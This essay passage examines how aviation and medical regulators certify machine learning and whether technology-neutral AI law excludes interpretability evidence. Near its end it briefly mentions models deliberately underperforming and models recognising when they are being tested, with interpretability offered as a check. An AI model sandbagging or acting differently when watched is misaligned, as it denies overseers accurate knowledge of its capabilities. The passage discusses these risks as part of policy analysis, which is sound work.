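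Aviation engineers want to use machine learning for jobs that conventional software does badly, such as helping pilots see in poor visibility (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, 2025). In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The specifications cover AI that assists people and AI that works with them as part of a team (Aviación al Día, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025). EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this framework to particular areas of aviation.

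Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade-press article, calls EASA's requirements technology-independent. That description fits the parts on human factors and ethics, which matter however the system works. It is less accurate for learning assurance, EASA's term for evidence that a learning process produced a model that performs as required and generalizes to new inputs, including evidence about the training data. EASA's earlier guidance lists learning assurance among the concepts for data-driven AI, and a rule-based system has no learning process to assure.

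The same guidance separates explanations for pilots and other users from explanations for engineers and accident investigators. Interpretability research could contribute to the second kind, where the applicant chooses the method, but a map of the network's features is of little use to a pilot on final approach.

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, only for machine learning. It grew out of SAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, which analyzes why companies can't rely on the existing standards for AI. The main reason is that nobody can trace a network's weights back to requirements in the way DO-178C demands for code. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the two bodies, describes how engineers draw a boundary around the trained model and the data processing it needs. The new standard applies inside the boundary,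 and DO-178C and the other existing standards continue to apply outside it.

The first issue covers only models that learned from labelled examples and no longer change, and a company can't use it for software above Level C. At Level C, DO-178C requires only statement coverage, the weakest of its three coverage measures, so the lack of a good substitute for these measures in neural networks matters least there. In place of traceable code, the draft relies on requirements for data, process and performance. SAE and EUROCAE describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". After long requiring evidence about the internal structure of software, the field has partly returned to measuring behaviour for learned components.

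| Document | General parts | Parts only for machine learning | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's proposal | Human factors, ethics | Learning assurance | Proposed in November 2025 |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | None, because existing standards cover the rest of the system | The whole document | Draft |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Most of the guidance | Particular details | In development |

The joint standard is behind schedule. The first SAE ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

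### Would the same layers work for AI?

Aviation's system has a general core and supplements for the particular techniques a company chooses. This is attractive for AI because regulators would not have to choose between requiring identical evidence from everyone and requiring no evidence about internals. A company that proves properties of its code follows DO-333, while its competitor runs tests and measures coverage. Neither has to produce the other's evidence, but both must satisfy the authority that the software does what it should and nothing else. The committee can also revise a supplement without rewriting the core, which is close to what Koops recommended for legislation.

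A supplement for interpretability could follow the same logic. Its drafters would start from a purpose, such as finding unintended functions, and specify what an analysis of a network must achieve to count towards it. They could not simply copy the conditions for formal methods, because a sound method never gives false reassurance, whereas a search with a probe or a sparse autoencoder often does. Moy and Ledinot note that DO-178C does not allow unsound tools for formal verification. Under that rule, a company could use interpretability to look for faults, but could not drop a test because the search had found none. The drafters would need a different condition, probably based on measured error rates, which is closer to how medical regulators qualify measuring tools.

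A more basic objection is that all these methods require a specification. For example, the designers of a network that finds the runway in camera images during landing can write down how accurately it must locate the runway, and can limit its use to paved runways in daylight with at least five kilometres of visibility. Engineers call these limits the operational design domain. They can check whether the training and test images cover it, and can switch the system off outside it.

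A general-purpose language model has neither a full specification nor such limits, and nobody can list the correct outputs in advance. "Do not help anyone build a weapon" is a kind of requirement, but engineers can't trace it to particular weights or derive a complete set of tests from it. DO-178C defines an unintended function as one that no requirement covers, so most of what a language model can do, including nearly everything its customers pay for, is unintended by that definition.

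This objection is strong against certifying the model by itself, but weaker against certifying a product built on it. The hospital system described earlier, which sorts patients by urgency, has a short list of outputs and a definable range of inputs, and its engineers can set an acceptable rate of missed emergencies. Engineers can also put ordinary software around a model. For example, an office assistant could pass every request to delete a file through a small program that waits for the user's confirmation. They could write that program's requirements in a few lines, trace them to the code and test every branch. The program would prevent unconfirmed deletions whatever the model had learned, provided the model had no other way to delete files. This approach would not work for bad advice, because no one can write an equally simple program that recognises it.

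## What medical device regulators accept as proof

Software that sorts patients by urgency or reads their X-rays usually counts as a medical device, so its manufacturer has to satisfy a medical regulator before selling it. Nobody can write a complete specification for the human body like the one aviation engineers start from, so these regulators can't demand one. They have spent decades working out how good a study must be, and when knowledge of a device's inner workings should change what the study has to cover.

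### Valid scientific evidence

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges evidence about devices by a test that dates from 1978. eCFR's *Medical Device Classification Procedures* (2026) shows that the section containing the test was still in the federal regulations in July 2026. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), a manufacturer "may submit any form of evidence", but the agency relies only on "valid scientific evidence" to decide whether there is reasonable assurance that a device is safe and effective. The FDA will therefore read an analysis of a neural network but may give it no weight.

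Valid scientific evidence can come from:

- well-controlled investigations
- studies with only partial controls
- objective trials that have no matched control group
- case histories that qualified experts have documented thoroughly
- records of substantial use in patients, if the device is already on sale

Qualified experts must also be able to conclude "fairly and responsibly" from the evidence that the device is safe and effective under its conditions of use. Isolated case reports, random experience, unsubstantiated opinions and reports with too little detail for scientific evaluation do not count.

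The FDA may still use this weaker material to identify a device whose safety or effectiveness is questionable. A short report that an X-ray system responds to a scanner mark could therefore prompt an investigation, but a short report that an engineer looked for such problems and found none could not support approval. For the search to count as evidence, the company would have to describe it in enough detail for experts to evaluate, probably including how often the method misses a real problem. The regulation therefore requires less detail to raise doubts about a device than to support its approval, and the reliability of interpretability methods suggests that regulators should make this distinction.

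The legal definitions of safety and effectiveness are about results, and neither requires the manufacturer to explain how the device works. A device is safe if its probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks when people use it as directed. It is effective if it gives clinically significant results in a significant portion of the patients it is meant for.

An analysis of a network's internals is easier to use as evidence of safety than of effectiveness, because the regulation expressly allows laboratory studies without patients as evidence of safety. Evidence of effectiveness must come mainly from well-controlled investigations, although the U.S. Code (2010) lets the FDA rely on other valid evidence if it is sufficient. A well-controlled investigation must have a stated objective, a way of choosing patients that limits bias, and a comparison, such as a placebo or an established treatment.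 It must also use a device whose design and performance are standardised. A company whose supplier replaces the underlying AI model every few weeks would struggle to meet that condition, because patients at the start and end of the study would have used different devices.

The amount of evidence the FDA requires depends on the device, its conditions of use, its warnings and people's experience using it. For example, software that moves suspicious X-rays to the top of a radiologist's queue would need less evidence than software that sends patients home without a radiologist reviewing their X-rays. Class III, the most demanding category, includes devices that support life or could present an unreasonable risk of injury, when other legal controls are not enough. Their manufacturers normally have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness without relying on the record of an earlier product.

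### Comparison with a device already on the market

Most manufacturers never have to make that full demonstration. According to an older figure in Shapiro's *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, about 98 per cent of devices that need premarket review reach the market through the 510(k) route, named after a section of the statute. On this route, the manufacturer compares its device with a "predicate", a similar device already legally on sale.

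FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014) explains how a new device is compared with its predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If the new device's technological characteristics, such as materials, design, energy source or software, differ significantly from the predicate's, the manufacturer must show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate, and the difference must not raise "different questions of safety and effectiveness". A different question is one that did not apply to the predicate and poses a significant concern for the new device.

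In one of the guidance's examples, a manufacturer has not shown that its new home blood sugar meter uses the same technology as the predicate. The FDA decides that this raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness, so the manufacturer compares both meters with an accurate laboratory instrument. If the new meter performs as well as the predicate, the FDA treats them as equivalent. Behavioural evidence is enough here because a wrong reading has much the same consequences whichever meter produced it.

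Another example involves a change of mechanism in the biological indicators that hospitals use to check that a steriliser has worked. These indicators contain hardy bacterial spores, and in the predicate a glow or colour change shows that some survived. The new indicator uses bacteria engineered to carry a plasmid, a small piece of DNA that codes for an enzyme, and the glow shows only that the enzyme is present. Some bacteria could survive without enough of the plasmid to produce a signal, and the hospital would then trust a steriliser that had failed. Because the new mechanism introduces this source of error, the FDA would refuse to treat the two indicators as equivalent.

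An ordinary comparison might have missed this problem if all the bacteria in the test carried plenty of plasmid. Reviewers knew which failure to look for because they knew how the indicator worked. The manufacturer could still apply for premarket approval or, if eligible, use the "De Novo" route for new kinds of lower-risk device, and it would have to find suitable tests for the plasmid. Similarly, a neural network that replaces a hand-written program could raise a different question if it might rely on image features that the old program never used.

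The FDA rarely rejects a device at this step. Reviewers usually accept that the questions are the same and move on to performance data. They first consider whether a description of the technology is enough. If it isn't, they consider laboratory tests, then animal studies, and finally clinical data. The agency's Office of Device Evaluation requested clinical data for fewer than 10 per cent of submissions in 2014. The statute also lets the FDA request only "the minimum required information" to decide equivalence. If tests on images from many hospitals would settle whether an X-ray system was equivalent to its predicate, the agency would have difficulty demanding an analysis of the network as well.

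The comparison can fail when reviewers underestimate a difference. RAPS's *New FDA Draft Guidance*, from a society of regulatory professionals, cites metal-on-metal hip implants, where failing to appreciate how new versions differed from their predicates had disastrous effects on patients. The metal surfaces rubbed together and could shed particles into the surrounding tissue. Because a cleared device can serve as the predicate for the next one, a series of small changes can also produce a device very different from any that doctors have studied in patients. The FDA later issued separate guidance, *Benefit-Risk Factors to Consider When Determining Substantial Equivalence* (2018), on weighing benefits and risks when a device's technology differs from its predicate's.

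### An AI that screens for eye disease

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first device to screen for diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the images. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's retinas, and the software reports whether the patient should see an eye specialist. IDx-DR had no predicate, so the company used the De Novo route.

The company tested IDx-DR on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites and compared its results with those of specialist readers. Among the 819 people with usable results, the software detected 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease (87.4 per cent) and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 who did not (89.5 per cent). Because only 198 people had more than mild disease, the detection rate is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 82 to 91 per cent.

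Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease. At those rates, the software would refer 87 of them and miss 13. It would also refer about 94 people who don't have it. Just over half of the referrals would be unnecessary, but only about 1.6 per cent of the people it cleared would have the disease. A regulator doesn't need to know how the software reached its answers to weigh these outcomes against the alternative, which for many patients is no eye examination.

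People can partly understand the software's structure, because it uses separate detectors for kinds of damage that eye doctors also look for, such as small haemorrhages. This gives engineers some reason to expect it to work on patients unlike those in the study, but the FDA cited the trial results when it announced its decision. The agency also dealt with the risk of unfamiliar images by authorising the software for use with one model of camera. If a company has tested only one camera, limiting the product to that camera is much easier than proving that the network ignores differences between cameras.

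The decision created a category for later products, whose manufacturers must describe their algorithms fully and provide clinical data on how often the software is right under the expected conditions of use. In 2020 the FDA cleared a competitor, EyeArt, through the 510(k) route with IDx-DR as the predicate. The FDA found the two products equivalent even though the companies had developed their algorithms separately.

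### How the EU evaluates medical software

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally needs assessment by a notified body. The manufacturer must carry out a clinical evaluation, for which it specifies the level of clinical evidence it considers necessary and justifies that choice. In 2020 the Medical Device Coordination Group, which brings together national authorities, published guidance that divides the evaluation of software into three parts:

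- Valid clinical association: whether the software's output corresponds to a real medical condition or bodily state. For eye screening, the manufacturer could cite decades of research that links certain damage in the retina to diabetes.
- Technical performance: whether the software accurately and reliably produces the intended output from its input. The manufacturer could test whether it finds that damage in a varied set of photographs.
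- Clinical performance: whether the output is useful for the intended patients in the intended setting. The manufacturer could check how many people in real clinics get the right referral.

The first part is difficult when a network uses patterns that nobody has described. Suppose a company trains a network to predict heart attacks from photographs of the retina. If there is no literature on the patterns it uses, the company would have to establish the association with its own patient data. But if engineers analyzed the network and showed that the prediction depends mainly on the width of blood vessels, the company could draw on existing research about vessel width and heart disease. It would still need the other two parts, because a network can use a sensible feature and measure it badly.

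EU manufacturers can also rely on clinical data from an equivalent device, but the conditions are stricter than for a 510(k). The devices must have similar technical, biological and clinical characteristics, and the technical ones include software algorithms. Under the Coordination Group's guidance, the algorithms must be similar in working principle, intended purpose and clinical performance, but manufacturers don't have to compare code. Two neural networks could therefore count as similar even if they had learned to rely on different features.

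Most AI devices that need a notified body also count as high-risk under the AI Act. In June 2025 the Coordination Group and the EU's AI Board issued joint guidance that treats the AI Act and medical device law as complementary and lets manufacturers keep a single technical file for both. The Digital Omnibus has since postponed the AI Act's duties for these devices to August 2028. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to the part of the AI Act's product list where most high-risk duties do not apply directly. Under that proposal, clinical evaluation would remain the main test of an AI device, and further AI requirements could come through medical device law.

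### Getting a method accepted in advance

A manufacturer that uses a new measuring method normally has to justify it in its own application, and a competitor using the same method may have to justify it again. The FDA's Medical Device Development Tools programme avoids this repetition by qualifying methods in advance. The method's developer proposes a context of use, which states what the tool measures, in which patients or devices, and for what decision. The FDA then examines whether the evidence shows that the tool works for that purpose. If so, any manufacturer can use the tool within that context without justifying it again. The tools include patient questionnaires, biomarker tests and laboratory or computer models.

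In May 2024 the FDA qualified an Apple Watch feature that uses pulse readings to estimate how much of the time a person is in atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heart rhythm. In trials of devices that treat the condition by destroying small areas of heart tissue, companies can use the estimate before and after the procedure as a secondary measure of whether the treatment worked. The qualification does not cover using the estimate as the main proof of success or in trials for other diseases.

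The FDA's 510(k) guidance applies the same idea less formally. A knee implant manufacturer may use the test methods that another company used for the same coating on a hip implant, if it explains why they still apply. This is easier to explain because the coating stays in the body for a similar time and bears similar loads in both implants. Methods used for a heart implant might not be appropriate.

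An interpretability method could fit this scheme if the context of use were narrow. For example, a laboratory might propose a procedure that checks whether networks for chest X-rays rely on scanner marks, to be used only for choosing extra test images. It could train 50 networks of several designs to rely on such marks and 50 others not to, then have independent engineers apply the procedure without knowing which were which. If they detected 45 of the first 50, the true detection rate would probably lie between 79 and 96 per cent. That may be good enough for choosing extra images, since a miss leaves the company no worse off than before, but not for letting the company skip the extra images.

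Lan and colleagues argue that interpretability findings remain underused in medical AI because the people who might rely on them cannot certify that they are valid. They cite reporting rules in biology and systems for grading clinical evidence as precedents. Under method qualification, a regulator would do the certifying, but someone would first have to write the procedure and pay for the trials.

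### When a computer model replaces an experiment

Manufacturers also submit evidence from simulations, such as a calculation of how much an implant heats up in an MRI scanner. FDA guidance from November 2023 explains how to show that a simulation model is credible, using a framework from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. The required effort rises with how much the model influences a decision and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be.

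Suppose a company simulates how the metal frame of an artificial heart valve bends over ten years, or about 400 million heartbeats. If it uses the simulation to choose which valve size to test in the laboratory, the simulation has limited influence, because the test can still reveal a weak frame. If the simulation replaces the test, the decision depends on the simulation alone, and an error could kill a patient. The company would then need much stronger evidence that the simulation is accurate, for example from comparing its predictions with the strain measured in real frames.

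This guidance covers models built on physics or another known mechanism and excludes purely data-driven models, including machine learning. The distinction is reasonable because engineers can check a physical model's equations against established science, while a neural network has no such equations. But the two factors make just as much sense for a network, and the FDA has applied them to AI in drug development. In draft guidance from January 2025, it asks companies to define a model's context of use, assess its influence and the consequences of error, and plan their evidence accordingly.

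In one of that draft's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a company wants to use an AI model to decide which trial participants can go home and which must stay in hospital for monitoring. The model's influence is high because it alone makes the decision, and an error could endanger a participant's life. If doctors also ran a blood test before sending anyone home, the model would have less influence and the company could justify providing less evidence. Scaling proof in this way is compatible with technology neutrality because the FDA can apply the same two factors, influence on the decision and the harm an error could cause, to every technology and let the form of the evidence differ.

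### Should regulators want explanations?

Babic, Gerke and colleagues argue in *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care* (2021) that regulators should not insist on explanations for medical AI. They distinguish models that people can understand directly from black boxes explained by a second program. The second program only approximates the black box, so it can give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the result. A doctor who reads that reason may trust the device more without understanding it any better. Babic and colleagues want regulators to focus on safety and effectiveness, with well-designed clinical trials where appropriate.

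Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam reached a similar conclusion in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainability in Health Care* (2021). One method they criticise is the heat map, which colours the parts of an image that most affected a network's answer. If the lower left lung is highlighted, the doctor still can't tell whether the network responded to signs of pneumonia there, the shape of the heart's edge, or something irrelevant. People tend to assume the explanation they expect. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough validation, including at hospitals that did not supply the training data.

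This criticism is strong against explanations of individual diagnoses, but weaker against using knowledge of a model to predict where it will fail. The best-known case comes from a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. One program, whose rules people could read, had learned a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. This was true in the data because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care. If doctors had used the rule to send these patients home, some would probably have died.

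The mistake would have improved the program's score in a test on more records from the same hospitals, since asthmatic patients there did survive more often. A trial in which doctors followed the program's advice could have exposed the mistake, but only by harming patients. The researchers also had a more accurate neural network, but they decided not to use it because it might have learned the same rule, or a worse one that they couldn't see. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, concludes that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can understand from the start. Ghassemi and colleagues could accept the case without changing their view of heat maps, because the researchers found the dangerous rule by reading a simple model, not by explaining a complicated one.

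A 2018 study by Zech and colleagues shows how validation and understanding can complement each other. They trained a network to detect pneumonia on X-rays from two hospital systems. On new images from the same systems, it ranked a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it 93 per cent of the time. At a third hospital system, the figure fell to 82 per cent. Networks could also identify almost perfectly which system an image came from. Pneumonia appeared in about 34 per cent of the images from one of the original systems and 1 per cent of those from the other, so identifying the system could help a network predict pneumonia.

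The external test showed that performance had dropped, and a regulator could have acted on that result alone. But the test covered only one more hospital system, and the company might sell to hundreds. The shortcut suggests that the hospitals at risk are those whose equipment or share of sick patients differs most from the training data, which the company can test. Regulators should therefore base their decision on clinical validation, as Babic and colleagues argue, while knowledge of the mechanism is most valuable for deciding where to validate.

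### What the FDA means by transparency

The FDA's main document on AI devices is a January 2025 draft guidance on managing them throughout their life cycle. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalising it is one of the agency's top priorities for the 12 months from October 2026. According to Mondaq's *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient*, the draft acknowledges that many models are opaque and therefore hard for users to understand.

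The FDA's remedy is mostly information for the people who use the device. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says the agency recommends clear labelling that explains what the AI does and its limitations. Manufacturers should also describe the model and its development in their applications. None of this requires manufacturers to work out what the network learned. MedTech Dive reports that Michelle Tarver, who heads the FDA's device centre, has said companies should validate AI algorithms in the population that will use them.

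Generative AI makes that validation harder because users can type almost anything. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. On its web page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency stresses that the paper is not guidance and does not propose policy changes. The fullest account of the paper is *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares applications to the FDA. It quotes a clear statement of technology neutrality from the agency, that the FDA "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices".

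The paper considers evaluating a device somewhat as medical boards evaluate doctors. A company would first run benchmarks on up to ten elements, such as whether the device recognises emergencies, stays within its intended scope, signals uncertainty and works equally well for people with different accents. It would then confirm the results under more realistic conditions, such as a "shadow deployment", in which the device processes real cases but doctors never see its answers. The riskiest devices might also need a prospective trial. Risk depends on how independently the device acts and on what happens if someone relies on a wrong answer, so advice on changing an insulin dose is considered much riskier than advice on treating poison ivy.

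All ten elements concern behaviour. The company would test the finished product and "not the foundation model standing alone", as Innolitics quotes the paper. This is sensible, because instructions and filters can change how the underlying model behaves. But an exam with a few hundred questions reveals less about a language model than about a doctor, which weakens the comparison between them. Examiners know how people learn medicine, and someone who can diagnose a rare heart condition can almost certainly read a thermometer. They cannot assume the same of a language model, because its abilities are much more uneven. The model may also have seen the questions in training, a problem the FDA acknowledges for public benchmarks.

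*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), by a device regulation specialist at a law firm, raises a more practical objection. Companies are supposed to set acceptance criteria before testing and derive them from the device's design requirements, but the FDA does not discuss how to write those requirements for a device whose outputs vary, a problem familiar to aviation engineers.

The FDA also suggests it might accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy whose clients would save money under this approach, strongly favours it. It argues that a study before launch covers only one version of a model, while monitoring can reveal failures that nobody predicted. The argument has merit for devices that change often. Lenz notes that the FDA has suggested similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them. Monitoring finds a failure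 only after patients have encountered it, so it suits mild, frequent errors better than rare, fatal ones.

### Confidential files about the underlying model

A device company that builds on another firm's language model may know little about how the model works or when it will change, although both affect safety, as Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains. In its discussion paper, the FDA asks whether model developers could voluntarily send it a confidential file that device companies could refer to in their applications.

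According to Innolitics, the file might cover the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures in health care, safeguards, and promises to give notice of updates. The list does not mention analysis of the model's activations, but a developer could presumably include it. This route would suit such evidence because the developer has the model's weights, which the device company usually lacks. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that filing would not authorise the model for any use and that device companies would still have to prove safety and effectiveness themselves. The FDA concedes that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" the information in such a file. More than 500 comments on the discussion paper gave the agency widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

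In the meantime, companies can avoid some of these problems by giving the language model less to do. Innolitics describes UpDoc, which the FDA cleared through the 510(k) route in December 2025, as a device in which a language model talks to the patient while fixed rules determine the medical decision. Reviewers can check those rules directly, much as they could check the small program that guards an office assistant's delete command.

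### Drugs without a known mechanism

Drug regulators have long approved products that nobody fully understands. Since 1962, US law has required substantial evidence from adequate and well-controlled studies that a drug works, but not an explanation of how. Doctors used aspirin for about 70 years before researchers discovered in 1971 how it reduces pain and inflammation. Doctors still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without a settled explanation of its effect.

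Regulators also have good reason not to accept a mechanism in place of results. In the 1980s, doctors gave drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats to people who had survived a heart attack, because such heartbeats were associated with sudden death. A trial then compared two of these drugs with a placebo in patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs had already been shown to suppress. Of the 755 patients who took the drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took the placebo. The doctors had been wrong to expect that suppressing irregular heartbeats would help these patients. An engineer could make the same kind of mistake by assuming that suppressing a pattern in a neural network has made the product safer.

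For some very rare diseases, however, no company can find enough patients for a normal trial. In November 2025 Vinay Prasad, then head of the FDA's biologics centre, and Martin Makary, then head of the FDA, described a "plausible mechanism" route for such cases. Their example was KJ, a baby whose genetic mutation left his liver unable to clear ammonia from his blood. Doctors in Philadelphia had treated him earlier that year with a gene-editing drug designed for his mutation.

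Under this route, researchers must know the specific biological abnormality that causes the disease, and the treatment must act on it. They also need good records of how the disease develops without treatment, confirmation that the treatment reached its target, and an improvement in the patient's condition. After success with several patients, a company could seek approval, but it would have to keep collecting evidence afterwards. Knowing the mechanism lets the FDA accept evidence from fewer patients, but the company must still show that those patients got better. The FDA can accept fewer patients only because the link between the mutation and the disease is so well established, and researchers have established such a strong link between a pattern in a neural network and the network's behavior in very few cases.

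## Whether neutral drafting keeps interpretability evidence out

The FDA sometimes accepts evidence from fewer patients when researchers know how a disease and its treatment work. The AI Act offers developers no comparable reduction in testing for an analysis of a network's internals. Neutral drafting could be the reason, even though no legislator set out to exclude such evidence. The argument runs like this:

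1. A neutral law cannot easily require one technique.
2. Companies produce the evidence that the law requires or presumes to be sufficient, and little else.
3. Standards bodies favour tests that work on any architecture.
4. Developers therefore seldom produce interpretability evidence for regulators.

If this is right, better interpretability methods won't be enough, because companies will still have little reason to show regulators the results.

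### The 2025 exchange on the draft Code

In spring 2025, while experts were finishing the EU's Code of Practice, the Commission asked for views on its rules for general-purpose models. Katalina Hernandez, who works on AI law and governance, urged safety researchers to respond in a forum post, *The EU is asking for feedback on frontier AI regulation*. Among other things, she wanted them to say which interpretability audits should count towards reducing systemic risk. In the comments, she objected that the Code's third draft did not mention interpretability, even in connection with transparency.

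Ariel Gil, whose organisation had supported the Code, gave two reasons for the omission. The drafters wanted the Code to be outcome-based, so it could not prescribe interpretability, and it mentioned evaluations mainly because the Act does. Gil also thought the techniques were not yet good enough to be mandatory.

If reliability is the obstacle, the drafters can add interpretability once the methods improve, but it will stay out even when it works perfectly if the problem is the form of the Code.

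The final Code weakens Gil's point about form. Its list of example methods includes human uplift studies and model organisms, which the Act never mentions. The drafters could have listed interpretability in the same way without prescribing it, so they did not have to leave it out to keep the Code outcome-based.

Hernandez replied by quoting an essay that recommended disclosure rules for interpretability. She conceded that such rules would not yet be very useful in an outcome-based code, but hoped for a way forward soon. She later proposed a short guide on how methods such as interpretability might fit into conformity assessment (Hernandez 2025, *Katalina Hernandez's Quick takes*). She also promoted an event that paired lawyers with technical safety researchers.

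### Amodei's case for disclosure

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. He hoped interpretability would become something like an MRI scan for AI, a check-up that reliably finds a wide range of problems. He expected this to take five to ten years, though Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

Amodei opposed a legal duty to perform such scans, because it was "not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". He wanted governments to require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Companies could then learn from one another, and outsiders could see which were behaving more responsibly. His company, Anthropic (2023), had already advised the US government to invest in interpretability research but not yet make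 it mandatory.

By June 2026 Amodei no longer thought disclosure was enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he called for mandatory third-party tests of the most capable models and for giving the government power to block their release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three risks.

The accompanying legislative proposal, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), would give evaluators unredacted risk reports, access to the developer's most capable models, and reasonable answers to their questions. Its access clause does not mention weights or activations, although the government could act if an evaluator had too little access to do the job properly. Amodei was still interested in interpretability, and wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that whether developers lose control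 of a model depends partly on how well they can look inside it.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in how AI is regulated. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the company was winning the AI race when Amodei proposed slowing it down, and asks whether the industry should police itself. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. But self-interest doesn't easily explain why Amodei opposed an interpretability mandate. He wrote that Anthropic hoped interpretability would give it a "unique advantage" in industries that need explanations. A mandate would therefore probably have hurt its rivals more than Anthropic.

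### How well the steps hold up

A neutral law that covers many kinds of product generally cannot easily require one technique. A duty to analyse activations, for example, would make no sense for an expert system that sorts CVs. This is less of a problem for general-purpose models, because the leading ones are all large neural networks and the duty would exclude none of them. Legislators can also make a duty conditional, as they did with the AI Act's data rules for providers that train a model.

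The claim that companies produce only the evidence that counts with regulators fits the CV company well, because it would have to pay for an internal analysis and still run every test. The claim fits Anthropic badly, because Anthropic has published findings from inside its models that no regulator asked for. But a company that volunteers evidence also chooses what to leave out, and Amodei has urged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to put more resources into interpretability.

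The claim about standards is the weakest. International standards bodies have published a series on the robustness of neural networks, so a method does not have to work on every architecture to enter a standard. Sparse autoencoders would have trouble entering harmonised standards even if every AI product were a neural network, because their results are hard to reproduce.

### Drafting or reliability?

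Neutral law seldom excludes interpretability evidence, even where it does not require any. The CV company may put its analysis in the technical file, and a developer that follows the Code may use methods that are not on the list. A regulator may give this evidence little weight, but that may be a correct judgment of its reliability.

Decisions that no neutrality principle governs can help separate the two explanations. Sharkey and colleagues observed in 2025 that efforts to govern frontier AI rarely specify how anyone might use a mechanistic understanding of models. Their example is OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which committed the company to reducing biological risks without detailing the measures it might take. The framework was voluntary, so OpenAI was free to name any technique. They also found that developers still generally trained, tested, monitored and debugged their models without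 relying on an understanding of the internals, even though engineers have no legal reason to ignore a tool that would help them fix a model.

Sharkey and colleagues attribute the uncertainty about interpretability's role in governance largely to unsolved technical problems. They see several possible uses under the AI Act, such as eliciting dangerous capabilities, checking that a model is not deliberately underperforming, and investigating incidents. Anthropic has since begun to use evidence from model internals to study whether its models recognise tests, without needing a change in the law. Limited reliability therefore seems to explain the absence of interpretability evidence more than neutral drafting does, at least among frontier developers.

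### Who pays to make a method reliable?

But the law may itself be causing this unreliability. If regulators give no credit for interpretability, companies have less reason to improve it, and regulators can go on ignoring it. Hernandez makes a version of this point in *AI Interpretability, Explainability and the mechanistic reality that Compliance Frameworks miss*. She worries that without a specific mandate, developers may not be motivated to keep interpretability funding from being diverted to capabilities work.

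Anthropic's spending shows that some companies will pay for the research anyway. But a company mainly needs a tool that finds faults, while a regulator also needs to know how many faults the tool misses. Measuring that requires blind trials on many models with planted faults. These trials are expensive, and the results may embarrass the company that pays for them.

Academic researchers have little reason to fill the gap. Orgad and colleagues complain that their field rewards new methods more than practical demonstrations and lacks an agreed standard of success. Even at a 2025 workshop on practical uses of interpretability, 21.8 per cent of submissions were flagged by at least one reviewer as insufficiently actionable. Orgad and colleagues suggest that policymakers' compliance requirements could push developers to act. The rejoinder is therefore most convincing about measurement, because without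 demand from regulators, interpretability may keep improving while nobody finds out how far to trust it.

But demand for interpretability evidence doesn't guarantee that researchers can produce it. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, argues in *On AI "Black Boxes"* that some of what a network learns may have no explanation that people could follow. He quotes Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, on the possibility that most features are too rare for researchers to find. Ball concludes that rules that require perfect explainability are unlikely to age well. This is a good argument against demanding a complete explanation, but a regulator could ask for less, such as a method that finds a stated share of planted problems.

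In an American car safety case, the Sixth Circuit let the government require technology that carmakers had not finished developing, but did not let it measure compliance with an imprecise crash-test dummy. This suggests that a legislature could push developers to improve interpretability, but would first need a test of whether they had succeeded.

### Ohm's argument for laws that go out of date

Paul Ohm, an American law professor, defends technology-specific drafting in *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010). He sees an advantage in the fact that a surveillance law naming a technology goes out of date as the technology changes, because legislators then have to reconsider what they want to allow. A neutral law extends to new technologies automatically, so nobody may ever debate whether it should.

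The Code's requirement for state-of-the-art evaluations is an example of the problem Ohm describes. It could one day cover interpretability, but nobody has to decide, by a set date or after a set event, whether it does yet. A clause requiring the Commission to review the reliability of interpretability every two years would at least ensure that someone considers the question.

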